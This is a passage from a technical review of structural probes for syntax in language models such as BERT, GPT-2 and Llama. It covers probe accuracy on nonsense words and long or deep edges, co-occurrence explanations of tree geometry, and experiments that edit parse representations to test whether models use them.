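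They tested the structural probe and the perceptron parser on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. All the scores fell. The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with positional information.

The structural probe did worse by comparison. One baseline ignored the words and guessed the most typical tree for a sentence of the given length. BERT's distance Spearman was higher than this baseline's by only 0.078 on ordinary sentences and 0.037 on nonsense sentences. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that joined each word to the next.

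The probes evidently use word meaning as well as grammar. For example, a probe could put "ate" near "apple" because "apple" is often the object of "ate". But the drop is hard to attribute to one cause, because the invented words are new to both the language model and the probe. BERT's vectors for these words might contain less syntax, or they might contain it in a form that a probe trained on ordinary words misses. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about what BERT has learned. They say a fair test would also train the probe on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do this.

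### Words that are far apart

In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", an exact Pythagorean embedding would keep "mouse" and "moves" at squared distance 1 no matter how many adverbs came between them, because the adverbs attach to the verb.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* shows that probes on real models fall well short of this. The study trained structural and Polar Probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on web text and 80,000 templated sentences. In the adverb sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on the edge connecting them by about 40 percentage points.

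Accuracy also fell for edges deep in the tree. At a depth of 10 in the web text, the probe did about as well as the model's vectors without a probe. To separate depth from word distance, the study used nested sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", stay next to each other but get deeper as nesting increases. Accuracy on this edge still fell with depth, although it was higher than on the outer edges, whose words are farther apart.

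A single prepositional phrase can cause errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun "cat" is next to the verb but two edges from it in the tree. The probes often joined "moves" to both "cat" and "mouse", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. They did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so that either could be the subject. BERT-large, which reads a sentence in both directions, made this mistake somewhat less often.

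Accuracy depended little on how predictable a word was from its context. The study suggests that probes should therefore be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep edges. Both this finding and the seemingly contradictory results with invented words can be true, because an unexpected real word, unlike an invented one, still appeared in the model's training data.

Despite these errors, the probes were far more accurate overall than word order alone or the model's own vectors. The study offers several possible causes for the effect of word distance. Most edges in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which could bias B towards short gaps. The model might also encode syntax in a non-linear form that no matrix can recover, or it might parse some sentences incorrectly. Training the probe on more long edges would test the first possibility. If accuracy on distant words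 rose, B would be the source of the error, and the vectors could be closer to a Pythagorean embedding than current scores suggest.

### Which relations the probe recovers

Vigneaux and colleagues found a similar effect when they scored each grammatical relation separately. Their regression uses three properties of a relation to predict the share of its edges that the probe recovers:

| Property of the relation | Coefficient, BERT-base |
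|---|---|
| Average logarithm of the word distance | −0.252 |
| Spread of that logarithm | +0.163 |
| Diversity of the head words | −0.082 |

Doubling the typical distance between the two words lowers the predicted recovery by about 17 percentage points if the other properties stay the same. Greater spread in that distance raises the predicted recovery. Vigneaux and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of short edges among relations with varied distances.

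Diversity is a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. A relation whose heads are all verbs of speaking would have low diversity even if the verbs were all different. Each additional bit of head diversity means roughly twice as many distinct kinds of head, and lowers the predicted recovery by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect. The coefficients had the same signs in all five models, and the three properties explained 61 to 75 per cent of the variation in recovery.

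The theorem predicts neither effect, because an exact embedding gives every edge the same length. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a sign that the model's syntax is not fully abstract. A fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" would work equally well for any verb, but the probe does better when the heads are similar.

Word distance fits the recovery scores better than edge length in the probe space does. If edge length determined recovery, multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries would be hard to recover and adverbial clauses would be easy. Nine tenths of multiword expressions join adjacent words, and nine tenths of passive auxiliaries are within two words of their head, but covering nine tenths of adverbial clauses takes a distance of 17 words. The edge lengths and recovery scores come from different models and probes, so measuring both with one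 probe would be fairer.

A probe may need little syntax to recover a fixed phrase such as "up to" or "as well as". Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models learn relations of this kind by detecting familiar word sequences. They looked for evidence in a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order. In that model, multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, and the effects of word distance and head diversity largely disappeared or changed sign.

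This model's best UUAS was only 9.3, although its vectors are as long as BERT-base's and the theorem applies to the same trees. Random guessing would do about as well, since a random tree on a 20-word sentence would score about 10 on average. The score is so low that the ranking of relations may not mean much. It is also surprising, because ELMo's context-free vectors also lack word order information and still reach 26.8. Something besides the missing word order is probably lowering the score, and running the same code on an ordinary RoBERTa would help identify it.

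## Why would a language model arrange words this way, and does it use the arrangement?

Explaining why BERT's vectors follow the parse tree does not show that BERT uses this arrangement to predict words, because a pattern can arise as a by-product of training and have no effect on the model's output.

Two main ideas could explain the arrangement. The network's layers could build the tree by adding to each word's vector a vector from the word it depends on, or the geometry could follow from the statistics of which words occur together. Both could be true, since the statistics might explain what a model learns and the additions might explain how it computes it.

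### Adding vectors layer by layer

BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, networks in which each layer adds to a word's vector instead of replacing it. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) describes this running total as a linear accumulation of what every component contributes. Some of the components are attention heads, which copy information from one word's vector to another's. (An attention head has nothing to do with the head word of a phrase.)

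Additions of this kind could produce a random branch embedding through the gradual procedure in the Google PAIR note. Written as an addition, the change to a child c with parent p in each round is

$$\alpha\,(x_p + v_c - x_c).$$

To make this change, a transformer layer would need an attention head that finds the parent $p$ and copies its vector. The rest of the layer would have to supply $v_c$ and subtract part of the old position. The word's vector from before the first layer could serve as $v_c$.

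The subtraction is necessary. Suppose each layer simply adds the parent's current vector to the child's, and the original vectors are perpendicular with length 1. After two layers, "of" is at $v_{of} + 2v_{reserves} + v_{has}$ and "reserves" is at $v_{reserves} + 2v_{has}$. Their squared distance is 3, although they are one edge apart in the parse tree.

With the subtraction, the tree forms from the root down, because a word's vector can settle only after its parent's has. Even with a small α and random starting points, an edge's expected error is at least as large as that of the edge above it.

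BERT's layers show the opposite order, with links inside phrases tending to form before links to the main verb. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to BERT-base and BERT-large on 40,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences. They scored the edges between the main verb and its direct dependents separately from the edges inside phrases such as the subject and object. For each group they computed an expected layer, the average layer at which UUAS improves, weighted by the size of the improvement. For example, a gain of 20 points at layer 2 and 10 points at layer 5 gives an expected layer of 3. The edges around the main verb had the highest expected layer in both models and all four sentence types. In "The concert caused a major stir", BERT would tend to link "major" to "stir" before linking "stir" to "caused".

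Additive updates can also run from the bottom up, but then later layers have to repair earlier edges. Suppose an early layer adds the vector for "field" to "The", which puts the two words at squared distance 1. If a later layer adds the vector for "has" to "field", that squared distance rises to 2, and another layer has to add the vector for "has" to "The" as well. Sending vectors from children to parents instead would build phrases first without repairs, but "has" would collect the vectors from both of its branches and end up at squared distance 6 from "field".

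The bottom-up order may partly reflect word distance, since edges inside phrases are usually shorter than edges to the main verb, and probes recover short edges more easily. Someya and colleagues also applied each probe to a weighted mix of the current layer and all earlier ones, which can hide cases where a later layer overwrites earlier structure. Their printed formula uses plain distance, not squared distance.

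GPT-2 is harder to explain by updates from parent to child. It reads from left to right, so a word's vector cannot depend on later words, and four of the seven dependents in the oil sentence come before their parents. Yet Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues found in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) that GPT2-XL reaches a distance Spearman of 0.85, the same as BERT-base.

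They suggest that later words partly determine the tree. After "Even though the band left the party", GPT-2's vectors link "party" to "left". If the next word is "went", its vector is closer to "party" than "left" is, which changes the spanning tree even though the earlier vectors stay the same. This can't explain every case, because in the oil sentence "21" should be three edges from "of", but GPT-2 has to compute both vectors before it processes the words that connect them.

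Experiments on attention heads give little support to the idea that a few specialised heads build the syntax. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) took four heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a different noun. The model's predictions still fitted the subject better than the other noun. Interfering with these heads had a stronger effect than interfering with random heads on only one of two measures. But such heads carry information from child to parent, and the experiment tested predictions, so it does not rule out updates from parent to child.

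### Geometry from word statistics

Word2vec learns from how often words appear near each other. Its vectors can be built from the leading eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrence scores,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words i and j close together and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the two words were independent. The inner product of two word vectors then approximates their score.

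In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied this to WordNet's noun hierarchy, in which an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. They found that the average score falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words.

The proof uses symmetry. If the score depends only on distance and every node has two matching branches, swapping the branches leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors can then be chosen so that each one either gives the same value to all words at the same level or contrasts the two branches below a single node. If the score is also positive and decreases with distance, the main contrasts between large branches come before those between smaller ones. In a small tree of organisms, the first component depends only on level, the second separates plants from animals, and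 the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word binary trees from WordNet and compared the predicted components with those of real vectors. The match was much closer than for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, which are the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word.

Park and colleagues explained similar geometry by its function. For a model to change "bird" to "fish" without changing whether the word refers to an animal, the part of the vector specific to birds should be perpendicular to the part that all animals share. Each concept's vector is then its parent's vector plus a perpendicular step, much like each word's vector in the canonical embedding.

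Gemma's refinements are close to perpendicular. But Nava and Wyart found the same pattern in vectors computed from their co-occurrence formula alone, so near-right angles are not evidence for the functional account over the statistical one. The statistical account also predicts the order of the components and the match with word2vec. A language model could still use the geometry once it exists.

Co-occurrence does not by itself produce a Pythagorean embedding. If the inner product of two words d steps apart is $cq^d$, their squared distance is

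$$2c\,(1 - q^d).$$

The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted has q ≈ 0.29. Words one, two and four steps apart then have squared distances in the ratio 1 : 1.29 : 1.40, whereas a Pythagorean embedding requires 1 : 2 : 4. The angle between two edges that meet at a word has cosine (1 − q)/2, so it is about 69 degrees, which is closer to the 60 degrees of random points than to the 90 degrees of a Pythagorean embedding. The distances are still in the right order, so a minimum spanning tree would recover every edge, as with the RBF kernel. The embedding is nearly Pythagorean only when q is close to 1, meaning that co-occurrence falls very slowly.

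Both accounts concern hierarchies of word meaning, which stay the same from sentence to sentence. "Owl" and "bird" are always the same distance apart in WordNet, so a model can learn that distance from averages over many texts. Distances in a parse tree depend on the sentence. "Field" is one edge from "has" in the oil sentence and could be six edges from it in another, so no average can give the right distance in both. Gemma's unembeddings are the same in every sentence, so they cannot encode a particular sentence's parse tree.

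For the statistical argument to carry over to parse trees, the dependence between two words in a sentence would have to weaken as their tree distance grows. That is plausible, since a verb usually constrains its subject more than it constrains an adjective attached to the subject. Training would also have to make the inner products of contextual word vectors follow this dependence. A theory links word2vec's vectors to co-occurrence, but Nava and Wyart describe extending it to transformer training as an open challenge. Finally, the network would have to infer the parse of a sentence absent from its training data, for which it has no counts.

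Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, designed artificial languages with adjustable ambiguity and adjustable correlations between parts of a sentence. To explain how deep networks learn to parse these languages, they proposed an algorithm that uses correlations at different scales to resolve local ambiguities. The algorithm's predictions held in convolutional networks and transformers. Networks can therefore learn to parse from statistics, at least in languages whose trees all have the same depth, but this does not explain why distances between the networks' vectors would match the tree.

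### Editing the parse inside BERT

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT uses its parse trees by changing them partway through the network. They began with ambiguous sentences in which one word was hidden, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if she saw the boy while the dog fell.

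They ran BERT-large up to a chosen layer, then held a trained probe fixed and adjusted the word vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output came close to one of the two parses. They passed the adjusted vectors through the remaining layers and measured how the probabilities of the candidate words changed. The test covered 243 sentences of this kind and 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where an adverb such as "immediately" fits one parse and "she" fits the other.

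Edits based on distance probes moved the predictions in the expected direction. With a three-layer non-linear probe, which worked better than the linear one, edits towards the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers 6 to 14 and some others. At layers 4 to 21, plural verbs were more probable after these edits than after edits towards the singular parse. Edits based on depth probes had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of parse.

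The negative results turned out to be partly false. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, pointed out that if a model stores syntax twice, a probe may learn to read one copy while later layers use the other, so editing the probe's copy has no effect. They found this redundancy in BERT-base, where each half of a word's vector carried almost as much information about the word's depth in the parse tree as the whole vector.

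To reach all the copies, they hid a random part of the vectors from the probe during training (dropout). With these probes, depth edits also changed BERT's word predictions, and the question-answering model's output changed too. Editing its vectors towards the correct parse improved its answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Two models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect.

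The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats this kind of improvement as evidence that a model can misrepresent a feature, which goes beyond showing that a probe can decode the feature. By that standard, the question-answering model represents syntax, but it could do so without using squared distances.

Eisape and colleagues made similar edits in GPT-2, with probes based on a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack and repeatedly either links the top two or moves on to the next word. One probe predicted these steps from distances and depths in a linear probe space. Another used a small neural network with no built-in geometry. Only edits through the neural network had the expected effect. At layer 2 of GPT-2 small, they made the continuations that fitted one parse about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, which would be a factor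 of 20, so it may mean 3 bits.)

| Study | Model | Basis of the edit | Expected change in output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues (2021) | BERT, word prediction | Distance | Yes |
| | BERT, word prediction | Depth | No |
| | BERT, question answering | Distance or depth | Little or none |
| Tucker and colleagues (2022) | BERT, word prediction | Distance or depth, with dropout | Yes |
| | BERT, question answering | Distance or depth, with dropout | Yes |
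| | BERT, sentence inference | Distance, with dropout | No |
| Eisape and colleagues | GPT-2 | Linear distance and depth | No |
| | GPT-2 | Neural network | Yes |

Eisape and colleagues conclude that parsing in such models may be "stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based". They used dropout for the edits, so redundancy is less likely to explain the geometric probe's failure. But that probe also parsed less accurately, which may have made its edits less precise.

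### Why a changed prediction is weak evidence for squared distance

The edits change more than distances. In the plural reading of the sentence about the boy and the dog, the two nouns are one edge apart, and in the singular reading they are three edges apart. To bring them closer, gradient descent on a linear probe moves the vector for "dog" in proportion to

$$-B^TB\,(h_{dog} - h_{boy}),$$

and the vector for "boy" in the opposite direction. This makes the two nouns more alike in every feature that the probe uses. If a later layer detects a feature such as "part of a list", the prediction will change even if nothing in the model computes a distance.

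For a single pair of words, the exponent affects the size of this push but not its direction. The success of the non-linear probes is even harder to interpret, because no single matrix B defines their distances.

A transformer could use squared distance in principle. An attention head gives each word a score based on an inner product, and we can expand the negative squared distance as

$$-\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 = 2h_i^TB^TBh_j - \|Bh_i\|^2 - \|Bh_j\|^2.$$

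The first term on the right is an inner product of the kind that attention computes. The second is the same for every word j, so it drops out when the head normalises its scores. The third would have to come from elsewhere in the vector for word j. In a canonical embedding with its root at the origin, this third term is the depth of word j. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that looks for an attention head whose weights match a probe's matrix in this way.

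### Newer models

No study published from 2024 to 2026 seems to have edited syntactic distances in a larger model and measured its word predictions, but a few have done something similar.

Chen and Chin changed one word's vector and measured the effect on probe distances. In "What did she expect him to eat?", they replaced the early-layer vector for "expect" with that of a verb such as "think", leaving the words unchanged. In theory, this should move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" closer together, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. Probe distances therefore respond to the model's computation, but Chen and Chin leave open whether its predictions rely on them.

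In their 2026 work on structures that a text describes, such as family trees, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how changing a vector affected the model's answers. They added the direction that the Polar Probe had learned for a relation to the correct answer's vector in Llama 3 8B, or subtracted it. This changed the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. The experiment tested directions rather than distances, and relations between people or objects rather than syntax.

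Even an accurate probe may rely on directions that hardly affect the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes for various concepts to directions that strongly influence the model. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, and steering the model with the probes worked substantially better. A structural probe could also rely on directions with little effect, since it is trained only to match the parse tree.

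Comparisons between parse trees and grammatical performance are also inconclusive. Someya and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". The edges around the main verb tended to form too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. But the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences, too few to establish a best time for the tree to form.

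Agarwal and colleagues checked whether a probe recovered the edge that mattered most for a grammatical choice, such as the edge between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases. Models may therefore get agreement right without the distances that the probe measures, or the probe may miss a relation that the model represents in another form.
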